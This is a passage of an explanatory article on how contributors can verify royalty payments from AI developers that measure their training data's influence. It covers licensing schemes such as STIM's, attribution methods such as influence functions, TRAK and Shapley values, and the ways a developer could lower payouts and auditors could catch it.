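# How contributors can verify AI royalty payments when the developer measures their data's influence

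## Who measures and who pays in AI compensation schemes?

AI companies often train generative models on large collections of existing text, images and music without permission from the people who made them. Authors, news publishers and record companies have sued many AI companies over this. The main alternative to lawsuits is licensing, in which the rights holder consents and the company pays. Some licences pay a flat amount for each work, while others tie payment to how much a work influenced the model's output. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) develops the second approach into a formal framework for paying copyright owners in proportion to their contribution to the generated output.

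A scheme that pays contributors by their data's influence needs someone to estimate that influence. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour or a given output. They give each training example or rights holder a number, called an attribution score, and these scores determine who is paid and how much.

A novelist who doubts a royalty statement can compare the publisher's sales figure with what bookshops report. Contributors to an AI model have no similar outside figure to compare with an attribution score, which is calculated from the model and its training data. The AI company normally keeps both private, and it may pay less when the score is lower. Whether contributors can check their payments depends on who measures their data's influence and which steps between the company's revenue and the final payment an outsider can inspect.

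A contributor is a person or organisation owed payment for the use of their work in a model's training data. The developer is the company that trains and operates the model and owes the payment. The attributor runs the data attribution and is either the developer or an outside firm. The payment pool is the total money to be divided among contributors in a period, and a payment share is the fraction one contributor receives. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers can lower such payments, uses the same three parties and adds a fourth, the user who receives the generated output.

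### STIM's licence for AI music

STIM is the Swedish performing rights organisation (PRO), a body that licenses the public performance of songs and divides the fees among the more than 100,000 songwriters and publishers it represents. In September 2025 it signed what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music, with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make covers and AI-generated compositions. STIM deliberately kept the pilot small, including only works whose songwriters and publishers it had asked one by one, starting from recordings in the catalogue of Cora Music, its subsidiary for subscription music. Others may join later, but a songwriter will need the agreement of every co-author and of whoever owns the recording, according to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*.

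Under STIM's licence, the developer pays a fixed fee each time it trains a model, a share of what users pay for the AI service, and a share of the revenue that the generated music earns, for instance on a streaming platform, according to *STIM and GenAI Licensing* (Gozzi, 2025), a presentation by STIM's head of business development. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an early account of the licence, reports that the fee depends on the number of works and the size of the developer's business, but found no published revenue shares or examples of actual payments. Gozzi told Euronews that returns to rights holders would grow with demand for the AI service (Desmarais, *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*).

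Charging on output as well as training needs a legal argument, because the developer plainly copies works only during training. STIM relies on section 2 of the Swedish Copyright Act, which gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work and make it available to the public. STIM argues that training reproduces the works, that offering the AI service makes them available, and that the influence of the original music persists in what the service generates. Swedish law gives no copyright to music generated entirely by AI, so the claim to money from output depends on that persisting influence.

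The same reasoning explains why STIM divides the money by two different rules. It splits the training money equally across all the works in the licence, because the developer copies and analyses each work in much the same way during training, and no output yet exists by which to rank the songs. A publisher with fifty works in the licence therefore receives fifty equal shares. If the fee were $100,000 and the licence covered 1,000 works, each work would earn $100, and a contributor could check that sum by knowing the fee, the number of works, and whether their own works were included.

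Money from AI output is harder to divide. STIM's stated principle is that rights holders should receive compensation in proportion to what their works contributed, and an equal split would pay a song that left no trace in the generated music as much as one that shaped most of it. STIM's *License for AI services* therefore requires the developer to use an attribution provider that the licensor has approved. The provider analyses the generated music to work out which recordings and compositions influenced it, and to what extent. The developer must then give STIM these analyses, together with identifiers such as the ISWC, the international code for a musical work.

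STIM's preferred provider is Sureel, a start-up that Warner Music Group has since bought, as Houghton reported in *Music Tech News* (2026). Sureel's software has to be in place during training, when it learns and stores numbers that later help estimate each training example's percentage of influence on an output. The company's patent calls these numbers static attribution vectors. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* pointed out that, because of this design, musicians cannot use the software to collect from companies such as Suno and Udio, which trained their music generators without Sureel's involvement. The technology is also proprietary, so songwriters see at most its results.

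STIM calls attribution relatively new and untested, and is initially asking for monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. Where attribution gives no reliable basis for payment, STIM will use "analogy-based distribution", dividing the output money according to how the developer used the works in training. This replaces influence on the output, which is unknown, with use in training, which is known. The fallback is sensible, but it means that a judgement about reliability can change what a songwriter earns even when the songs and the model stay the same.

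CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, published the launch announcement as *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*. It called neutral third-party attribution mandatory and promised revenues that are "auditable in real time". The licence terms support a narrower claim. An outside firm calculates the influence instead of the developer, but the developer still operates the model, supplies the generated music for analysis and collects the money from third parties. STIM, not the individual songwriter, receives the analyses.

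### Who measures in other schemes

SOCAN, the Canadian PRO, has also chosen an outside attributor, though it is at an earlier stage. SOCAN (2026) announced in July that it would recognise Musical AI, a Canadian rights technology company, as an approved attribution partner. Both organisations say AI companies should use music only when its creators have opted in. Musical AI assesses influence on the recording and on the composition separately, which matters because different people often own the two. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) reports that no royalties are being paid yet. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* describes a pilot in which the partners will run Musical AI's existing tools on publicly available AI-generated music to find out whether the results are accurate enough to base payments on. Testing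 public output needs less cooperation from developers than building software into training.

Soundverse, which sells an AI music generator, both measures influence and pays contributors. Its *AI Music Licensing Rates* describes a programme in which rights holders supply audio for training and earn a payout, scaled to influence, every time a user generates music that draws on their audio. Its *How AI Music Enables Sustainable Creative Careers in 2026* describes a six-stage process that starts with licensed data, goes on to attribution of each output, and ends with recurring payments. Contributors can see Soundverse's calculations in dashboards and transparency reports, but the dashboards give them no independent way to check the results. Both documents are marketing material, and neither explains how Soundverse computes influence.

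A second Soundverse product avoids measuring influence. A musician can train a model, which Soundverse calls a DNA, on their own catalogue and charge other users between $0.99 and $9.99 for exports made with it, according to Soundverse's *Earn with DNA*. The contributor's income depends on the number of exports, which is much simpler to measure than influence, although Soundverse still does the counting. Soundverse's current guide, *DNA help center*, warns that the earnings page does not by itself guarantee royalties, payout dates or eligibility.

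The large stock-image companies do not base payments on influence. Adobe trained the first commercial version of Firefly, its image generator, partly on pictures from its Adobe Stock marketplace, and in September 2023 it paid a bonus to the people who had supplied them. Adobe (2023) stated that the bonus was not guaranteed, varied by contributor and was at its own discretion. Adobe based the third bonus on the images and videos it had considered for training between June 2024 and June 2025, and on the number of licences those items sold in the same twelve months (*Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors*, 2025). A photograph that sells well can therefore raise its owner's bonus even if it had no effect on Firefly. In a thread on Adobe's own forum, *Adobe firefly bonus programme in 2025* (2025), a designated community expert told a contributor that Adobe had never revealed a precise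 formula. The FAQ that Adobe updated on 16 September 2026 still included the bonus programme.

Shutterstock differs because it sells datasets to other companies that train models. It puts part of the proceeds into a Contributor Fund. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) quotes its payment rule, under which each person's share is proportionate to the amount of their content and metadata in the datasets that customers bought. The photographer Robert Kneschke collected payment data with a median of $0.0069 per image and multiplied this by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library to estimate a total of about $4.24 million. This is a rough extrapolation from a sample, since some images may not have been in any dataset. TurboSquid, Shutterstock's 3D-model marketplace, explains in *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?* that the company pools the earnings,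 pays them out every three to six months and lets contributors opt out. Contributors know what they have uploaded, but usually not which datasets included it or what the buyers paid.

Music licensing also relies on rough methods, including samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules, as the law firm Venable observed in *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026). Venable argued that AI attribution need only be fit for its purpose, but insisted that rights holders need records to audit payments. Contributors may be better served by a rough measure they can check than by a refined one they cannot.

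### From revenue to payout

A scheme that shares revenue arrives at each payment with the same short calculation:

**revenue counted × royalty rate × payment share = payout**

Suppose a developer counts $10 million of revenue in a year and owes contributors 10% of it. The payment pool is $1 million, and a contributor with a payment share of 2% receives $20,000.

Because the three figures are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the payout by the same proportion. If the developer counts only $9 million in revenue, the contributor receives $18,000. If the revenue is right but the attributor puts the payment share at 1.8%, the contributor also receives $18,000 and can't tell from the payment alone which error occurred. If both occur, the payout is $16,200.

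The royalty rate is the easiest of the three figures to check, since the parties fix it in a contract, and a contributor or the society that negotiated it can read the number there. The other two figures rest on five things that the contributor takes on trust:

1. **The revenue counted.** The developer decides which receipts belong in the total. Under STIM's licence these include money from third parties that use the generated music, while large advertising campaigns, television, radio and film need separate agreements, as STIM explains. A payment in the wrong category drops out of the calculation.
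2. **The works included.** A song that is missing from the list of works that the attributor scores earns nothing, however much it influenced the model. Extra works on the list can also take a part of everyone else's share.
3. **The method and its settings.** Different attribution methods give different scores for the same song, and so can the same method with different settings.
4. **The model measured.** The attributor has to run the method on the model that customers actually used, and not on another version of it.
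5. **The reported arithmetic.** Someone has to add up the scores, turn them into payment shares and multiply correctly, and then report the result that the calculation gave.

The schemes above require different amounts of trust. STIM splits training money equally, without an attribution method or a measured model, so contributors do not have to trust the method, its settings or the choice of model. For output money, all five matter. A Shutterstock contributor has to trust the contract value, the list of works and the arithmetic. An Adobe contributor has no published formula to check the arithmetic against.

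### Three ways to bend a payout

The most direct way to lower a payout is to report false scores. For example, the attributor might calculate a contributor's share as 2% but report 1.8%. Anyone who both reports a score and gains from its value can misreport it, including contributors. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), an economic analysis of contracts in generative music, considers creators who can alter their scores before reporting them. It proves that no linear contract, in which payment rises in proportion to the score, can deter creators from moving their reported scores closer to the average while keeping that average unchanged. The average payment also stays the same, so no royalty rate makes this unprofitable.

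The paper proposes that the platform should compute attribution itself, overseen by an auditor, a collecting society or a regulator. This addresses cheating by creators. But where the platform also owes the money, as at Soundverse, it gives the calculation to a party with a motive to understate what creators are owed, so a fair result depends mostly on the outside oversight.

A developer can also choose favourable settings and then report the result truthfully. In the payment rule that Keating and colleagues study, the attributor ranks the training examples by score at each point in an output, and the top *k* split the payment equally. Suppose a songwriter's two songs rank first and second throughout an output, and the next eight places go to recordings for which the developer owes nothing. With *k* set to 2, the songwriter gets the whole payment. With *k* set to 10, the songwriter gets a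 fifth of it. Both results follow the rule, so to object, the songwriter would have to know that the developer picked 10 and what the other choices would have given.

The hardest manipulation to detect is a change to the model that makes honest measurement give lower scores. Keating and colleagues isolated this case with a set-up in which an independent attributor holds authentic copies of the data, runs the method itself and examines the model that produced the output. The developer therefore cannot falsify scores, change the method or submit a decoy model, but it still controls post-training, the further training that developers routinely do after the main run. On a small text model trained on twenty public-domain books, post-training alone cut the authors' share of each dollar from $0.72 to $0.26 under one attribution method and to $0.60 under another. The money the authors lost went to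 works that cost the developer nothing.

This was a laboratory demonstration, not evidence that any company now does this, and the larger cut reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word-piece in the authors' own books from 68% to 48%. The result does limit what an audit of the scores can achieve, because an auditor who repeated the whole calculation would catch a false report but would obtain the same $0.26 here. Under STIM's licence, a developer that retrains a licensed model or trains it further must obtain a new licence, so a developer that kept to the terms would at least have to tell STIM that the model was about to change.

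## How do influence functions and Shapley values turn training data into payments?

Most attribution methods are based on how much worse a model would become if it were retrained without a contributor's work. Measuring this requires a utility function, a measure of model quality or behaviour whose value the attributor divides among contributors. For a model that generates text or music, the usual choice is the log-likelihood of an output, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces exactly that output. A higher log-likelihood means the model was more likely to produce it.

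### Leave-one-out value

A contributor's leave-one-out value is the utility of the model trained on everyone's data minus the utility of a model trained without that contributor's data. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for royalties on AI-generated music, defines a song's attribution score this way. If the full model gives a generated melody a log-likelihood of −100 and a model retrained without one song gives it −103, that song scores 3. A negative score means that the model would have been more likely to produce the melody without training on the song.

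A melody's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its notes, each given the notes before it. Deng and colleagues prove that a training song's score for a passage is therefore the sum of its scores for the individual notes. If a film-maker buys only eight bars of a generated track, the attributor can add up the scores for the notes in those bars and use the totals to calculate payments.

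The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Exact leave-one-out values require retraining the model once for every work, and the larger of the two datasets in *Computational Copyright* held 28,000 pieces of music. Sampling random subsets of the data still takes a lot of retraining. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) cites a study that trained three million small networks to attribute the predictions of one kind of image classifier.

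Leave-one-out value can also be too low for contributors whose data overlaps. If two publishers hold nearly identical archives, removing either archive changes the model little because the other supplies the same material. Wang and colleagues point out that both publishers could then score close to zero and earn nothing, even though the model depends on the material they both hold.

### The influence function

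An influence function replaces retraining with a formula. It estimates how the model would change if one training example counted slightly less, and extrapolates from that small change to complete removal. In the version that Deng and colleagues use:

**score of training song *i* for an output = − g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(*i*)**

- **g(output)** is the gradient of the utility. It is a list with one entry for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each entry gives the rate at which the output's log-likelihood would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
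- **g(*i*)** is the gradient of the training loss, the error that training reduces, on song *i*. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which is why the formula begins with a minus sign.
- **H** is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every parameter. It records how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, **H⁻¹**, converts the song's push on the model into an actual movement: far in directions where the loss is flat, and only a little where the rest of the data holds the parameters in place.

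A simple example is a model with one parameter, the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the numbers 1, 6 and 8 puts the centre at their average, 5. The model then generates the number 7. The gradient of the output's log-likelihood is 7 − 5 = 2, the loss gradients of the three training examples are 4, −1 and −3, and the curvature is 1. Each example's influence score is minus the product of its gradient and the output's gradient, divided by the curvature, which gives −8, 2 and 6. If negative scores count as zero and the money is split in proportion to the scores, the contributor of the 8 earns 75% and the contributor of the 6 earns 25%.

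Retraining gives a slightly different answer. Without the 8, the centre drops to 3.5 and the log-likelihood of the output falls by 4.125. Without the 6, the centre drops to 4.5 and the log-likelihood falls by 1.125. The payment shares are therefore 79% and 21%, so the contributor of the 8 would receive $786 from a $1,000 pool by retraining, compared with $750 by the formula. The results differ because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. In a larger dataset, each example matters less and this gap shrinks.

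Large neural networks pose a more serious problem because the classical derivation assumes that training has found the single lowest point of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train networks to that point, that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, and that the standard repairs to the Hessian move the estimate away from the leave-one-out value. The formula still has some theoretical support. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, under their assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of tracing an example's effect through every step of a long training run, even when the loss has many low points.

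### How TRAK and LoGra reach large models

A model with 8 billion parameters has a gradient with 8 billion entries for every training example and a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries. That Hessian is too large to store or invert, so practical methods work on compressed gradients.

TRAK, introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to perhaps a few thousand numbers. This roughly preserves how closely two gradients point in the same direction, which is most of what the formula needs. If each compressed gradient has 8,192 entries, the curvature table has about 67 million, which a single computer can handle. TRAK also treats the model's output as if it changed linearly with the parameters. To reduce noise, it averages scores over several separately trained models, so better scores require extra training runs.

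LoGra, introduced in 2024, reduces the computation needed for the compression itself. In each layer of a network, the gradient for one word or note is the product of two much shorter lists, one of the signals that entered the layer and one of the error signals that came back through it. LoGra compresses the two lists separately and multiplies the results, without computing the full gradient.

Deng and colleagues tested both methods against retraining. They retrained the model repeatedly, each time leaving out a random group of training pieces, and compared the change in log-likelihood with the sum of that group's estimated scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the groups in the right order, and 0 would be no better than chance. On classical piano music, TRAK reached 0.30 and LoGra 0.35. On the melodies and harmonies of pop songs, TRAK reached 0.37 and LoGra 0.41.

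Deng and colleagues conclude that attribution at scale is feasible. The scores clearly carry information, but with a rank correlation of 0.41, they would order more than one pair in three wrongly if the data are bell-shaped, which makes them a weak basis for telling one songwriter that they earned more than another.

Listening to the music would not help a songwriter check the result. Deng and colleagues also ranked the training pieces by how similar they sounded to the output, using three automatic measures, and the rank correlations with retraining were between 0.01 and 0.07. The similarity rankings matched the retraining results for the few most influential pieces and almost none of the others. Removing some pieces that sounded unlike a generated track made the model noticeably less likely to produce that track.

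### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the overlap problem is a general rule for dividing what a group earns together. A contributor's Shapley value is the value they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Take three contributors, A, B and C. A model trained on A's data alone has a utility of 50, and so does a model trained on B's alone. C's data alone gives 20. A and B overlap heavily, so together they reach only 60. A and C together reach 70, as do B and C, and all three reach 80. There are six possible orders of joining:

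| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **30** | **30** | **20** |

The leave-one-out values come from the last step alone. Removing A takes the utility from 80 to 70, removing B does the same, and removing C takes it from 80 to 60. Dividing a $1,000 pool in proportion to each set of values gives very different payouts:

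| Contributor | Shapley value | Payout | Leave-one-out value | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $375 | 10 | $250 |
| B | 30 | $375 | 10 | $250 |
| C | 20 | $250 | 20 | $500 |

Both calculations are correct, and each suits a different idea of fairness. Leave-one-out value measures what the developer would lose if one contributor left. A and B can stand in for each other, so neither has much bargaining power alone, and a market would probably pay them less. The argument for the Shapley value is that the model would fall from 80 points to 20 if both left. Leave-one-out payouts also depend on who owns the data. If one publisher bought both archives, its leave-one-out value would be 60 points, and C's payout would fall from $500 to $250 although the data and the model had not changed. The Shapley payouts in this example would stay the same.

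For larger groups the average has a formula:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]**

φᵢ is contributor *i*'s Shapley value, N is the number of contributors, and v is the utility function. The sum runs over every group S that does not include *i*, and |S| is the size of the group. The final bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*. For A in the example, the formula gives (1/3 × 50) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 50) + (1/3 × 10) = 30.

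Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Wang and colleagues give them as follows:

- **Dummy player:** someone who adds the same fixed amount to every group receives that amount. If they never add anything, they receive nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two contributors who add the same amount to every group receive the same.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the utility of the whole group.
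- **Linearity:** the values for the sum of two utility functions are the sums of the separate values.

Three of these are enough to work out the values in the example without any averaging. C adds 20 to every group, so C's value is 20. A and B are interchangeable, so their values are equal. The three values must add up to 80, so A and B get 30 each. Linearity lets the attributor add a contributor's values across many outputs.

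The number of groups doubles with every new contributor. Three contributors require 7 training runs, and twenty require more than a million. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest their method for cases where a few owners hold most of the copyrighted data. They tested it on paintings by four artists, logos from four brands and five collections of text, taking a model they had already trained on other material and training it further on each combination. They also point to a newer technique, In-Run Data Shapley, which calculates the values during a single training run.

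KNN-Shapley reduces the computation by replacing the model with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for which it gives exact Shapley values. This classifier labels a new item by a vote among the *k* most similar training items. It has no parameters to train, and only the order of similarity matters, so each test item requires just one sort of the training data. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose *ZK-VALUE* system proves such scores cryptographically, describe KNN-Shapley as the standard tractable substitute.

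Suppose *k* is 1 and the test item is a photograph of a cat. The three training photographs, from most to least similar, are labeled cat, dog and cat. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The dog photograph has a negative value because it makes the classifier wrong when it joins after the least similar photograph and before the most similar one. The least similar photograph has a positive value because it gives the right answer when it joins first. The attributor computes these values in a fraction of a second, but they measure influence on the simple classifier, not on the model that earns the developer money. KNN-Shapley also needs labeled items, so it suits classification better than song generation.

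### From scores to money

Turning attribution scores into payments requires a payment rule. Deng and colleagues compared three, all of which pay only the *k* training pieces with the highest scores for each generated piece. The first pays the *k* pieces equally, and Keating and colleagues later attacked this rule. The second pays in proportion to the scores. The third pays by rank, so the second piece gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much as the first, and so on. Suppose a generated song earns $100 for contributors and the top three pieces score 6, 3 and 1. Equal payment gives each of them $33, proportional payment gives them $60, $30 and $10, and payment by rank gives them $55, $27 and $18.

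Deng and colleagues then simulated payments for 500 generated pieces to the 28,000 training pieces in their pop dataset. The share of all the money that went to the best-paid 1% of training pieces depended heavily on *k* and on the rule:

| Payment rule | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
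| By rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

The first column partly reflects the size of the simulation, because 500 generated pieces with one winner each can pay at most 500 of the 28,000 training pieces. The simulation also treats every training piece as a separate earner, whereas a record company may own thousands. Even so, the attribution scores were identical throughout the table, so a contributor who had verified all of them would still need to know *k* and the payment rule to check a payout. Under equal payment, the piece in 500th place earns as much as the piece in first place, while the piece in 501st earns nothing, so a tiny error in a score can eliminate a payment.

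Wang and colleagues' royalty proposal has no cut-off. A contributor's payment share for an output is their Shapley value divided by the sum of all contributors' Shapley values, with negative values set to zero. The utility of a group of contributors is the log-likelihood of the output under a model trained on their data. The attributor can measure this utility against a baseline model trained only on public-domain material. The rule gave sensible results when an output had a clear source. For paintings in the style of one of the four artists, that artist had the largest share.

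The results are less convincing when an output has no source among the contributors. Wang and colleagues prompted an image model for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, while the four contributing brands were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The four shares were nearly equal, which they consider correct because no brand gets an undue share. But payment shares always add up to 100%, so the rule pays out the whole pool even when no contributor's data mattered much. Wang and colleagues also concede that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning when only the ratios between values count.

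Shapley values could also set the developer's share. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as an extra player without whom no group produces anything. In the example with A, B and C, the developer's Shapley value would be 46.7 out of 80. From $1,000 of revenue, the developer would keep $583, C would receive $125, and A and B would receive $146 each. In their experiments, the developer's share was also much larger than any contributor's. This proposal would replace the royalty rate, the one figure that contributors can read in a contract, with another calculated score.

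A busy service produces millions of outputs a day, too many to score individually. Wang and colleagues propose scoring a random sample, averaging the payment shares, and multiplying by the day's income. They note that this is accurate only if prices and shares are independent. Suppose a developer sells equal numbers of $1 and $9 songs, and a contributor's share is 10% of the $1 songs and 50% of the $9 songs. For every $10 earned from one song at each price, the contributor is owed $4.60, but the average share of 30% would pay only $3.00.

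### How far honest results differ

Two honest attributors can follow all the steps above and still calculate different payouts, partly because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data, so the same data can produce different models.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether leave-one-out values stand out from this noise. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 colour photographs, with and without each training image, and repeated the training with ten different seeds. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect. Researchers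 usually want a p-value below 0.05. The average was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs when the initial parameters varied, and 0.025 and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied.

For most pairs, then, even exact retraining could not show that a single image had any effect. Nguyen and colleagues found a stable effect in a minority of pairs and recommend trusting attribution only for those. They also found that a gradient method called Grad-Cos gave steady scores for the digits, with an average p-value of 0.003, even though the leave-one-out values were mostly noise. They call such scores overconfident. An auditor who ran Grad-Cos twice would get consistent results and could wrongly conclude that they were accurate.

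Very small changes in training order can affect an example's influence score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice and swapped the positions of two examples between the runs. One example received a high score when the model saw it early and a much lower score when the model saw it later.

Panda and colleagues also tested a language model that people use in practice, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on a set of instructions to which they had added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. They repeated the training with three seeds and compared their own method, f-INE, with LESS, an established gradient method. Relative to its average, an example's score varied 64% less between seeds under f-INE than under LESS. f-INE also ranked more than 60% of the slanted Biden examples in the top fifth, compared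 with 44% for LESS. Noise therefore depends partly on the method, and a developer could keep using LESS honestly and still give contributors less reliable scores.

Averaging over many seeds does not fully solve the problem, because the attributor still has to decide what to average. Panda and colleagues compare two training examples, one whose removal changes the model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, and another whose removal changes it by 1 point in only one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, though few people would call the two effects the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that, in a small prediction task, the example with the largest average effect was not the one whose removal most changed the whole range of possible results.

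Large groups of data give steadier results than single examples, so a large publisher can trust its score more than a poet with twelve poems can. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 160 million and 410 million parameters trained with different seeds. Apart from one run where training failed, the kinds of text that contributed most were broadly the same from seed to seed. Wang and colleagues likewise expect noise to matter little when each contributor owns a whole collection, but warn that shares for very small collections could be noisy.

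In the same comparison of seeds, the kinds of text that contributed most changed during training, at similar stages in each run. An attributor that scores an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, would therefore reward different kinds of text from one that scores the final model. Using more seeds would not remove that difference, because it comes from the choice of checkpoint rather than random variation between runs.

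The choice of test outputs can reverse a result. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with text, the owner of EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, had a negative Shapley value when the test text was a medical abstract. The same owner had by far the highest value when the test text came from EuroParl itself. A developer that scored only English-language outputs could pay that owner nothing, even if it calculated the values correctly.

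Attribution methods also disagree with one another. In a test published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues found the training sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model with those sentences and another without them. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they knew which sentences had taught the model the answer. They then checked how many of each method's ten highest-scoring sentences were among them.

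The results varied widely by subject for models trained on up to 5.6 billion word-pieces. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the right pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best figures were 35% and 26% on two training collections. Of the three influence methods, K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, did best on grammar, while TrackStar, which estimates curvature from how the gradients vary together, did best on facts. GradSim, which leaves out the Hessian, was consistently the weakest.

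For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. Paying the top ten equally would therefore give about two-thirds of the money to writers who had not stated the fact. This may not be a mistake, since Sindlinger and colleagues think that models partly learn to guess an answer from how often a name appears. But a contributor who wrote the fact down would find the payout hard to understand, and they warn that errors in influence scores could lead to unfair compensation. They used a single seed and models far smaller than commercial ones. They also note that earlier work on models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters found the documents supporting a fact among the 500 top-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

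There is no neutral default for scaling gradients, because either choice can favor some training examples over others. Without scaling, a few examples with very long gradients can dominate the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this by scaling every gradient to the same length. They believe that this raised the scores of very short texts, because 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

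Theory doesn't settle the choice of method either. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that design choices with no theoretical justification beat earlier, principled methods by a large margin on image generators. Even two methods that agree may disagree after further training. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, TRAK and LoGra agreed on the authors' share before the extra training, but afterwards LoGra gave the authors more than twice as much as TRAK did for the same model.

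### What an auditor has to tolerate

An auditor who recalculates a payment share will rarely get exactly the developer's figure. The acceptable difference depends on what the auditor is checking.

An auditor who has the same model, data, code, settings and random numbers as the attributor can recompute an influence score. The two results should agree apart from rounding, so the tolerance can be tiny. A match shows that the attributor ran the agreed calculation, but not how close the score is to what retraining would have given.

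An auditor who checks a score by retraining has to allow a much wider tolerance. Suppose a contributor's share of a $1 million pool is 2%, or $20,000, and honest results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The auditor's result varies just as much, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. To limit false accusations to one in twenty audits of honest developers, the auditor has to accept differences of up to about 0.55 points. If the auditor's figure is 2%, a reported share of 1.5% would pass, and the contributor would receive $15,000.

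A developer could use that leeway to underpay a contributor by running the calculation with ten seeds and reporting the lowest result, which would average about 1.7%. The contributor would lose roughly $3,000, and most audits would accept the reported figure because it came from a genuine run.

Karchmer and colleagues identify a related problem with error tests. An honest developer can only estimate the best possible scores, so an auditor who sets the tolerance too low will reject honest work. But a developer that slightly raises the scores of contributors it favours may increase the overall error so little that it still passes the test.

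The total paid to outside contributors is a better figure to test than any one contributor's share. Noise in an honest measurement raises some shares and lowers others, so the total should vary less from run to run. A developer that wants to save money has to move shares from outside contributors to data that costs it nothing, which lowers the total.

Results from different methods differ too much for any audit tolerance to cover. In the three-contributor example, C receives $250 under one method and $500 under the other, and an auditor who accepted both figures would have to accept almost any amount in between. Before the developer sees any results, the contract has to specify the method, the utility function, the checkpoint, the test outputs, the payment rule, the treatment of negative scores and the procedure for choosing seeds. Otherwise the developer can try several reasonable combinations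 and keep the one that pays the least.

Even if the developer chooses the random seed honestly, a contributor can be underpaid for a long time. If the developer sells access to a model for two years before training a new one, a songwriter whose score came out low by chance will receive the same low share every month.

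## Can a developer cut payouts while following the agreed method?

Besides picking a lucky random seed, a developer can lower a contributor's score through post-training. Developers are free to post-train a model after the main run, and this changes every attribution score calculated afterward. Two groups of researchers each found that a developer could use this freedom to steer the scores on small models, without falsifying a score or departing from the agreed method.

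Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible if each party does best by behaving as the rule's designers intended. The usual practice of charging for AI-generated text by the token (a word or part of a word) does not meet this standard. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that the provider can quietly use a cheaper model and keep the difference, because the text is generated on its own computers. Influence-based royalties have a similar weakness, because a developer with two equally good versions of a model earns more from the one whose influence scores favour material on which it owes no royalties.

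### An experiment with twenty books

Keating and colleagues carried out the more direct test, which they designed to favour contributors. They gave an independent attributor the authentic books and the deployed model, and assumed that the developer does not know the attribution method and never sees a score. A real developer would at least see how much it paid each time and could learn from that, so contributors might do worse in practice. The test also requires the model to keep benefiting from the contributors' books, because a developer that left them out of training would rightly owe less.

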